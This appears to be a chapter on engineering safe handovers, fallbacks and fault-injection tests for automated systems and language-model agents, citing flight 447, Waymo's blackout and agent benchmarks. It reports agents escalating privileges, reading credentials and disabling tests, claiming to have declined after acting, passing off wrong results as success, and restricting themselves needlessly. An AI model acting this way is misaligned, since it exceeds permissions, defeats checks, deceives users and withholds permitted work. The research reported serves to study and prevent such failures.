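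A poor handover explains the crew's failure to diagnose the problem better than it explains the long climb. In similar events on other flights, almost all the crews that heard a stall warning thought it was irrelevant, so these pilots were not unusual in being confused. But those crews did not stray far from their flight paths. The BEA lists several possible reasons for the climb, including surprise and overload, but could not determine which was right.

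### What a handover must contain

The crew received control of the aircraft, but little of the information that its computers already had.

| What the person needs to know | What the crew of flight 447 received |
|---|---|
| What has failed | Messages about the autopilot and other systems, but none about the airspeed |
| Which readings are still good | No indication |
| Which protections have gone | A message that protections were lost, although some remained |
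| What to do first | No reference to the procedure for unreliable airspeed |
| How much time there is | No indication, and the aircraft left its safe range of flight in under a minute |

Time is the hardest of these to provide. If a person needs two minutes to understand the situation and the system becomes dangerous after one, better messages will help only a little. The fallback mode has to keep the system safe for the second minute, or the handover has to start earlier.

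A handover should also cover what the agent has done so far. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a help-request form that asked for the problem, the evidence, what the agent had tried, why it needed outside help, what help it wanted and when work could resume. The agents almost always named the problem and the help they needed. But in 35.7% of the forms, they only partly described their progress and which of their changes they had tested. A colleague who relies on such a form to take over may repeat finished work or trust an untested change.

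For the tank, a good message would let the person act without having to work out what happened in the last ten minutes. It might read, "The level gauge has been frozen at 1.50 m since 14:05. The depth estimated from the flow meters is 0.90 m, but this is unconfirmed. Both valves have been closed since 14:15. Please measure the depth by hand before 14:45, when the building will need water."

An agent that asks for help also has to specify what is missing. *Don't Start What You Can't Finish* (2026) separates cases where an agent should ask what the user wants, ask for a missing tool or permission, or decline because the task is impossible in its environment. A general "I need help" would leave the person to work out which case applies.

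### When hundreds of cars ask for help at once

On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to cross, and they wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog.

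According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's regulator, some lights had failed by noon without causing the cars notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal and answers slowed, and at about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended its service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo notes that some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic.

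*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and that others obstructed fire crews at two incidents. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent most of one 53-minute call on hold. Reports of problems peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, since cancelling new trips does not move a car that is already stuck. The city acknowledges that its records can't fully separate the cars' effects from those of the power cut. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative described a "small number of instances" in which the company's cars obstructed emergency vehicles.

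The delays grew so quickly because requests arrived faster than remote staff could answer them. As an invented example, suppose the staff can answer ten requests a minute. At nine requests a minute, they mostly keep up. At 15, the queue grows by five cars every minute, so after 20 minutes 100 cars are waiting and the last one will wait ten minutes. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo declined at a public hearing to disclose how many remote operators it has for each car.

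Each car's decision to wait was sensible, because crossing at the wrong time could kill someone and requests were usually answered promptly. But waiting does more harm when hundreds of cars do it together, and a rule based on one car at a time doesn't account for this. The usual assumption that requests arrive independently is wrong when they share a cause, as is the assumption that redundant sensors fail independently.

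Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out. The second change should help more. When a single traffic light appears dark, the car's cameras might be wrong, so it is worth having a person check. In a known blackout, nearly every light that appears dark really is out, so confirming the blackout once can replace hundreds of requests. But the mark has to be up to date, and it won't help if the surge has a different cause, such as an earthquake or a failed phone network.

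San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Missy Cummings of George Mason University, who argues for regulating how companies use remote assistance. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the mayor called for statewide standards covering emergencies and major events after Waymo cars were involved in gridlock during the Fourth of July celebrations, which came after the blackout.

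Fleet designers can plan for times when no help is available. A car that has waited two minutes could pull over to the kerb, if that is safe, instead of staying at the junction. Staff could also respond first to cars that are blocking a road. Waymo told the hearing that it had created a triage system for such problems.

### Limiting what an agent may change

Designers can reduce the damage from an undetected fault by limiting how much an agent changes before it gets independent confirmation. The limit should apply to the total change as well as to each step. With the drifting gauge, the controller added only 2 extra litres a second, but the tank still overflowed.

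Suppose instead that the controller may add at most 400 extra litres before someone confirms the level. In a tank with an area of 2 square metres, this raises the water by 20 cm, from 1.50 to 1.70 m, and the controller reaches the limit after 200 seconds. If the gauge has drifted, the limit prevents an overflow. If the outlet pipe has cracked, the extra water was needed, and the level will fall once the controller stops adding it. So the controller should also request help when it reaches the limit.

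Boeing made a similar change when it limited MCAS so that a false angle-of-attack reading could activate it only once. In a fleet, the limit can apply to how many units change at once. Amazon, for example, planned to cap how much capacity a load balancer can remove.

### Returning to normal operation

An agent that uses the same threshold for leaving and resuming normal operation may switch back and forth constantly. Suppose the tank's controller enters a fallback mode when its two gauges differ by more than 10 cm. If the difference wavers between 9.5 and 10.5 cm, the controller could change mode every few seconds. Engineers avoid this with two thresholds, an arrangement called hysteresis. The controller might leave normal operation at 10 cm and resume it only after the difference has stayed below 5 cm for ten minutes.

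On flight 447, the flight directors, which are bars on the pilots' displays that show how to steer, resumed by themselves at the wrong moment. They had disappeared when the speeds became inconsistent, and they came back several times. Four seconds before the sustained stall warning, they reappeared, now set for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute, and the pilot may have followed them. The autopilot came back only if a pilot pressed a button. The BEA recommended a review of whether the flight directors should also require a button press.

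In December 2010 the European aviation regulator told crews in this situation not to reconnect the autopilot until the airspeeds had been consistent for 30 seconds. That wait is reasonable for ice that blocks a probe continuously and then melts, but it would be too short for a fault that comes and goes. A gauge that sends a bad value at random, once every ten minutes on average, has a 95% chance of passing a 30-second trial and a 5% chance of passing a 30-minute one.

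For the tank, a controller could readmit a failed gauge in four steps:

1. Find out why the gauge failed. If nobody knows, assume that it will fail again.
2. Compare its readings with an independent source without acting on them. The level must move during this trial, or a frozen gauge could pass.
3. Give the gauge a low weight at first, and check every reading. The computers on Qantas flight 72 skipped this check after a hold.
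4. Correct any estimates, records or plans that used the bad readings.

The controller should also keep a count of past failures. A gauge that has failed and recovered five times in a week needs repair, even if it did well in its latest trial.

### How often language-model agents stop when they should

Chen and colleagues tested whether coding agents recognise that they are stuck by adding obstacles, such as a read-only folder, to 102 solvable programming tasks. They ran eight model configurations with a limit of 80 steps. When the agent needed outside help, it had collected enough evidence to know this in 98.6% of runs, but in 33.5% it continued until it ran out of steps. It usually had enough evidence early, after seven or eight steps on average.

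In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had enough evidence by step 5 to conclude that it lacked permission to edit the code. It then tried to gain administrator access, read protected credentials and disabled the test it was supposed to pass. All the unsafe requests the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence to stop.

Adding the form for requesting help cut the share of runs that used every step from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the share with unsafe requests after that point from 3.89% to 0.68%. The form came with instructions on when to use it, and its presence signalled that not finishing was acceptable. This fits the catalogue experiment, in which agents needed permission to abstain as well as evidence. The form also caused a few agents to give up on problems that a retry would have solved. One model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, rarely used the form, but its success rate after the obstacle was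 removed rose from 7.6% to 21.8% when a monitor in the harness prompted it to review its remaining work.

Liu and colleagues tested both kinds of mistake with 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should act in one task, and a single change makes acting wrong in the other. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. On average, models were right 80.6% of the time when they should act and 59.1% when they should abstain.

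Conflicting evidence was the hardest category: agents got both versions right in only 28% of pairs. In one example, a file's own data gave its version as 2024, while the official register gave 2025. When the problem appeared during a task, 74% of the failures came after the agent had seen it in a tool result. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) similarly found that agents often continue when they lack a tool the task requires.

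The agents also took little account of how serious a mistake would be. They declined 63.0% of the tasks that would change something and 62.0% of those that only produced information, although a wrong change is usually harder to undo. In 2.6% of the runs where they should have abstained, they acted anyway or delivered the answer, then told the user that they had declined. This is rare but dangerous because the user has no reason to look for damage. The newest models may do better, but greater ability alone is unlikely to solve these problems, since a model's skill at completing tasks barely predicted its skill at abstaining.

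Agents can also stop too readily. *OptionWorld* (2026) tested six systems as long-term personal assistants and classified 1,936 of their failures. In 18.9% of these, the agent had restricted itself, for example by treating an unsupported assumption as a reason to wait. A developer who measures only how often an agent fails to stop could make this worse without noticing. Paired tasks avoid this, because an agent scores zero if it always refuses or always acts.

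## Testing an agent by injecting faults

Fault injection means deliberately introducing faults and observing what the system does. Developers can't just wait for faults to happen, because many are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to study in a live system (*When Messages Go Wrong*, 2026).

In June 2019, Boeing had nearly finished changing the 737 MAX's software after the crashes of Lion Air flight 610 and a second plane in Ethiopia. Test pilots from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, used a simulator to try 33 scenarios that a rare microprocessor fault might cause. One fault made the simulated aircraft dive aggressively, although HeraldNet reports that it had never happened in 200 million flight hours with the same computer on older 737s. Claims Journal (2019) reports that this result led to an extensive redesign of the flight computers. The FAA's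 *737 RTS Summary* (2022) describes a new monitor that shuts down false commands to the stabilizer, so that safety no longer depends on how quickly the pilots react.

### A test protocol

For the tank's controller, a test could go like this:

1. **List the faults.** For each row of the signal inventory, write down how the signal could go missing, freeze, drift, arrive late or stop meaning what the agent infers from it.
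2. **Inject one fault at a chosen moment.** For example, freeze the gauge at 1.50 m just as the outflow starts to exceed the inflow.
3. **Run the same task without the fault.** Keep everything else the same.
4. **Vary how long the fault lasts.** Freeze the gauge for ten seconds, then for the whole run, then on and off.
5. **Leave a route to recovery.** The controller might have a second gauge, or be able to close both valves and call for help. Include some cases where the only correct response is to stop and report the problem.
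6. **Score the end state against the known truth.** A simulator knows the real water level, so the tester doesn't have to rely on the display or the controller's own report.

The software that injects the faults could itself disturb the agent. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) checked for this by also running every task with the software on but injecting no faults.

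### Which faults to inject, and when

To get a realistic mix of faults, Iannillo and colleagues classified 57,240 online discussions about software that connects agents to tools. Explicit errors made up 70% of the failures they found, and 91% of the faults in the resulting mix were permanent. They warn that public reports over-represent persistent faults that are easy to reproduce. Public reports probably also under-represent silent faults, because someone has to notice a wrong value before reporting it.

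Less common faults can be more harmful than common ones. *Avis* (2021), a study of drone autopilots, found that sensor bugs made up 20% of all reported bugs but 40% of those that caused a crash.

A fault's effect also depends on when it is injected. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, made 5,000 random injections into driverless-car software over several weeks and found no safety hazard. They then used a model of the car to search for faults that would be dangerous at a particular moment. In under four hours, this search selected 561 faults, 460 of which proved hazardous. In one case, another car changed lanes and cut the safety margin from 20 m to 2 m. A false throttle command at that moment caused a collision.

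The comparison isn't quite fair, because the random tests included single flipped bits in a processor, while the targeted ones used extreme values. The 460 hazards also don't show how often a fault would be dangerous on the road, since the search selected for dangerous faults. But the result is a good reason to inject faults when the system has little safety margin left.

Random injection also makes comparisons between tasks harder. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) notes that a fixed chance of a fault at each step affects longer tasks more often. At 10% a step, a three-step task has a 27% chance of at least one fault, and a 12-step task has a 72% chance. Some runs have no fault at all, including 12.2% of Iannillo and colleagues' "faulted" runs. Leaving those runs out raised the measured drop in task scores from 60% to 67%.

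### Did the agent see the evidence?

A way to recover from a fault helps only if the agent uses it. In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested a fault in which a booking tool reported success but left the reservation unchanged. They first confirmed that an agent could discover this by reading the reservation again. They also gave the task with the fault only to agents that had solved it without the fault.

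Agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. In 57 of these they never saw the unchanged reservation, and in 27 they saw it only after relying on the report. In the other 17, they saw it first and relied on the report anyway. A harness that automatically reads the reservation back would probably help in the 57 runs. In the 17, the agent failed to revise its belief, so showing it the same record again may not be enough.

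In 26 of the 27 late cases, the agent no longer endorsed the false report by the end. That change doesn't undo anything the agent did in the meantime, so testers should check the external records as well as its final message.

### Equal success, unequal safety

The table compares two invented agents, each with 100 faulted runs and 100 fault-free runs.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Agent A | Agent B |
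|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | Share of faulted runs that end in the correct state | 60% | 60% |
| Detection rate | Share of faulted runs in which the agent treats the bad data as suspect | 90% | 55% |
| Silent wrong results | Share of faulted runs that end wrong while the agent reports success | 4% | 35% |
| Delay | Median number of steps from the fault to its detection | 2 | 6 |
| False-alarm rate | Share of fault-free runs in which the agent stops needlessly | 8% | 2% |
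| Cost in normal operation | Average tool calls in a fault-free run | 14 | 10 |

Agents A and B succeed equally often under faults, but A reported the failure in 36 of its 40 failed runs, while B presented a wrong result as correct in 35 of its 40. A developer who looked only at success under faults would miss this difference.

Agent B is better when nothing is wrong, so the choice depends on how common faults are. If an honest failure or a needless stop counts as 1 penalty point and a silent wrong result counts as 10, agent A gets 36 + 40 = 76 points over 100 faulted runs and agent B gets 5 + 350 = 355. Over 100 fault-free runs, agent A gets 8 points and agent B gets 2, not counting the extra tool calls. With these penalties, agent A is better if more than about 2% of runs have a fault.

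Detection delay can be misleading on its own because it covers only the faults an agent detects. An agent that misses all the difficult faults can still have a short delay.

### Replaying a failure with AgentCheck

Running an agent again rarely reproduces a failure. *Chronicle* (2026) explains that a model's output can vary even at its most repeatable setting, that tools read data that may have changed, and that retries alter how many times a step runs. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, reduce this problem by recording the tools' responses. Their software sits between the agent and its tools and runs a task up to three times:

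1. In the clean run, it records every tool response.
2. In the faulted run, it replays the recorded responses but changes one of them. If the agent then makes a call that isn't in the recording, the call goes to the real tool.
3. In an optional third run, the developer adds a possible fix and the software injects the same fault again.

The test suite has ten scenarios for each of 12 types of fault, four of which are security attacks. The table shows how many scenarios each agent passed.

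| Agent | Tool errors (of 40) | Bad data without an error (of 40) | Security attacks (of 40) | Total (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39 | 29 | 37 | 105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, in each of two harnesses | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 | 35 | 89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 | 13 | 38 | 77 |

Without the security attacks, the range is wider, from 39 to 68 out of 80. Every agent did worst on bad data that came without an error. In one scenario, the agent had to give India's current population, and the tool returned the 2011 census figure. Three of the five configurations presented it as current, although the response included the year.

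Mazumder and Lia then tried several fixes on Llama. Retrying failed calls raised its score on timeouts from 3 to 10 out of 10. The injected timeout didn't affect the repeated call, so this shows only that retrying can overcome a brief fault, not a lasting outage. On stale data, Llama passed 3 or 4 scenarios out of 10 whichever fix they used. A harness that checked the date in the response against a maximum age would have a better chance of catching stale data.

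With all the fixes switched on, Llama passed only 6 of the 10 timeout scenarios, fewer than with retrying alone, so developers need to test the combination of fixes they plan to use. Small differences in score mean little, though. When a tool answered the wrong question, Llama without any fix scored 1 out of 10 in the main comparison and 3 out of 10 in the test of fixes.

### What ReliabilityBench and ToolMaze add

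*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) varies three things together: how many times the agent repeats a task, how the user words it, and how often tools fail. Repetition matters because an agent that succeeds in 90% of independent runs will succeed ten times in a row only 35% of the time. Ordinary code scores each run by checking the final state, such as whether the right passenger has a confirmed booking. The benchmark also labels each type of fault by whether a retry can succeed, so a tester can tell a sensible retry from a futile one.

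The design is more useful than the results, which come from 20 tasks and two older models. Gupta reports that rate limits, where a service refuses requests that come too quickly, did the most harm. The success rate was 93.75% with rate limits and 96.25% with a mixture of faults, a difference of two runs with 80 runs in each group.

ToolMaze, which Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, introduced, has 400 tasks with known recovery routes. If several tools can do the same job, the fault strikes whichever one the agent calls first, so the agent can't avoid it by luck. Zhu and colleagues measure recovery only in runs that met a fault, and they count giving up as a recovery if the task has become impossible. They also measure wasted effort:

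recovery cost = 1 − (fewest calls needed / calls made)

If the agent made ten calls after the fault when four would have been enough, the penalty is 0.6. A failed run gets a penalty of 1.

The benchmark tests explicit and silent faults, each in temporary and permanent forms. The table shows average recovery rates when the prompt warned agents that tools might fail.

| | Temporary fault | Permanent fault |
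|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 81% | 38% |
| Silent | 28% | 18% |

A test that used only temporary explicit faults would make these agents look far more robust than they are. The warning helped a great deal in some cases, raising Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on temporary silent faults from 6.75% to 43.25%. But Zhu and colleagues designed the warning only for runs with faults, so the experiment doesn't show how many false alarms it would cause in normal operation.

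### How many runs are enough?

If an agent fails in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For p = 1% this is about 5%. So 300 runs without a failure support, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 1%. In general:

upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3 / number of runs

To support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. With very few runs, the exact limit is a little lower than this formula gives. For Llama's 10 out of 10 on timeouts, the exact limit is about 26%.

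Repeated runs of one task are not independent, because an agent may pass that task every time and fail a slightly different one every time. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) gives as:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (n − 1)

Here n is the number of runs per task, and ρ measures how similar the results for the same task are, usually from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 30 tasks, ten runs of each and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5. The 300 runs then count as about 300 / 5.5 = 55 independent ones, and seeing no failures supports only the claim that the failure rate is below about 5.5%. If ρ is 1, they count as 30 runs and the limit is about 10%. A tester with time for 300 runs therefore learns more about the failure rate from 300 different tasks than from 30 tasks repeated ten times.

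*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which make a similar correction when some runs do fail. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual formulas for error bars are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred data points. Panthi and Abdelfattah grouped their results by task because all four models worked on the same 80 tasks. They also interleaved trials with and without their notes in random order, so that a change in an online service would not affect only one group.

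### Can a model judge the results?

When the result is a written answer, testers often ask another model to judge it. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested such judges on simulated refund requests. A judge with 14 billion parameters saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. For four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, but it flagged the matching fault-free runs just as often because it had no way to detect these faults. A smaller judge that saw every step flagged 99% of the faulty runs, but also every fault-free one.

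Mohammadi therefore subtracts one rate from the other:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of matching fault-free runs flagged

This is zero for the first judge on those four faults, and about zero for the smaller judge overall. When the 14-billion-parameter model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged every fault of these four types and none of 100 fault-free runs. But the 95% interval for its false-alarm rate reaches 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real runs were faulty, only about 55% of its alarms would be correct. The model also missed most of the false promises that Mohammadi had added to replies.

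Judges also have trouble telling real success from a false claim of success. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), no judge scored above 0.65 on one benchmark, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, even when given the full task specification. Judges tended to treat long sequences of tool calls as evidence that the agent had finished.

Judges do better on narrow questions. Mazumder and Lia used one to assess whether an agent had noticed a fault, what it did next and whether it expressed uncertainty. The judge agreed with two human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. It makes sense to use a judge for questions like these, and code to check the end state and any required steps. The steps need checking because an agent can refund the right amount without confirming that the customer is eligible, and the end state will still look correct.

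### Faults and combinations outside the test

Testers can inject only the faults they have thought of. They can estimate how much this matters by asking someone who hasn't seen the agent's checks to write new faults. SilentGuard and the system by Panthi and Abdelfattah both did worse on faults outside their original design.

Combinations of faults are a bigger problem because there are so many. The overflow at Buncefield required both a stuck gauge and an inoperable switch, but AgentCheck injects one fault at a time, and ToolMaze leaves out faults that set off other faults. With 40 faults on the list, there are 780 possible pairs, and testing each pair 300 times would take 234,000 runs. Testers can start by pairing faults that share a cause and pairing each fault with a failure of the check that should catch it.

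An agent may also behave differently if it thinks the test is a simulation. Some runs should therefore mix signs of a simulation with signs of a real system, as happened by accident in the Claude models' cybersecurity exercises.

When a new fault appears in real use, developers can add it to the list. *Chronicle* describes a way to replay a recorded incident while running new code at chosen points, so that the incident becomes a permanent test of the fix.
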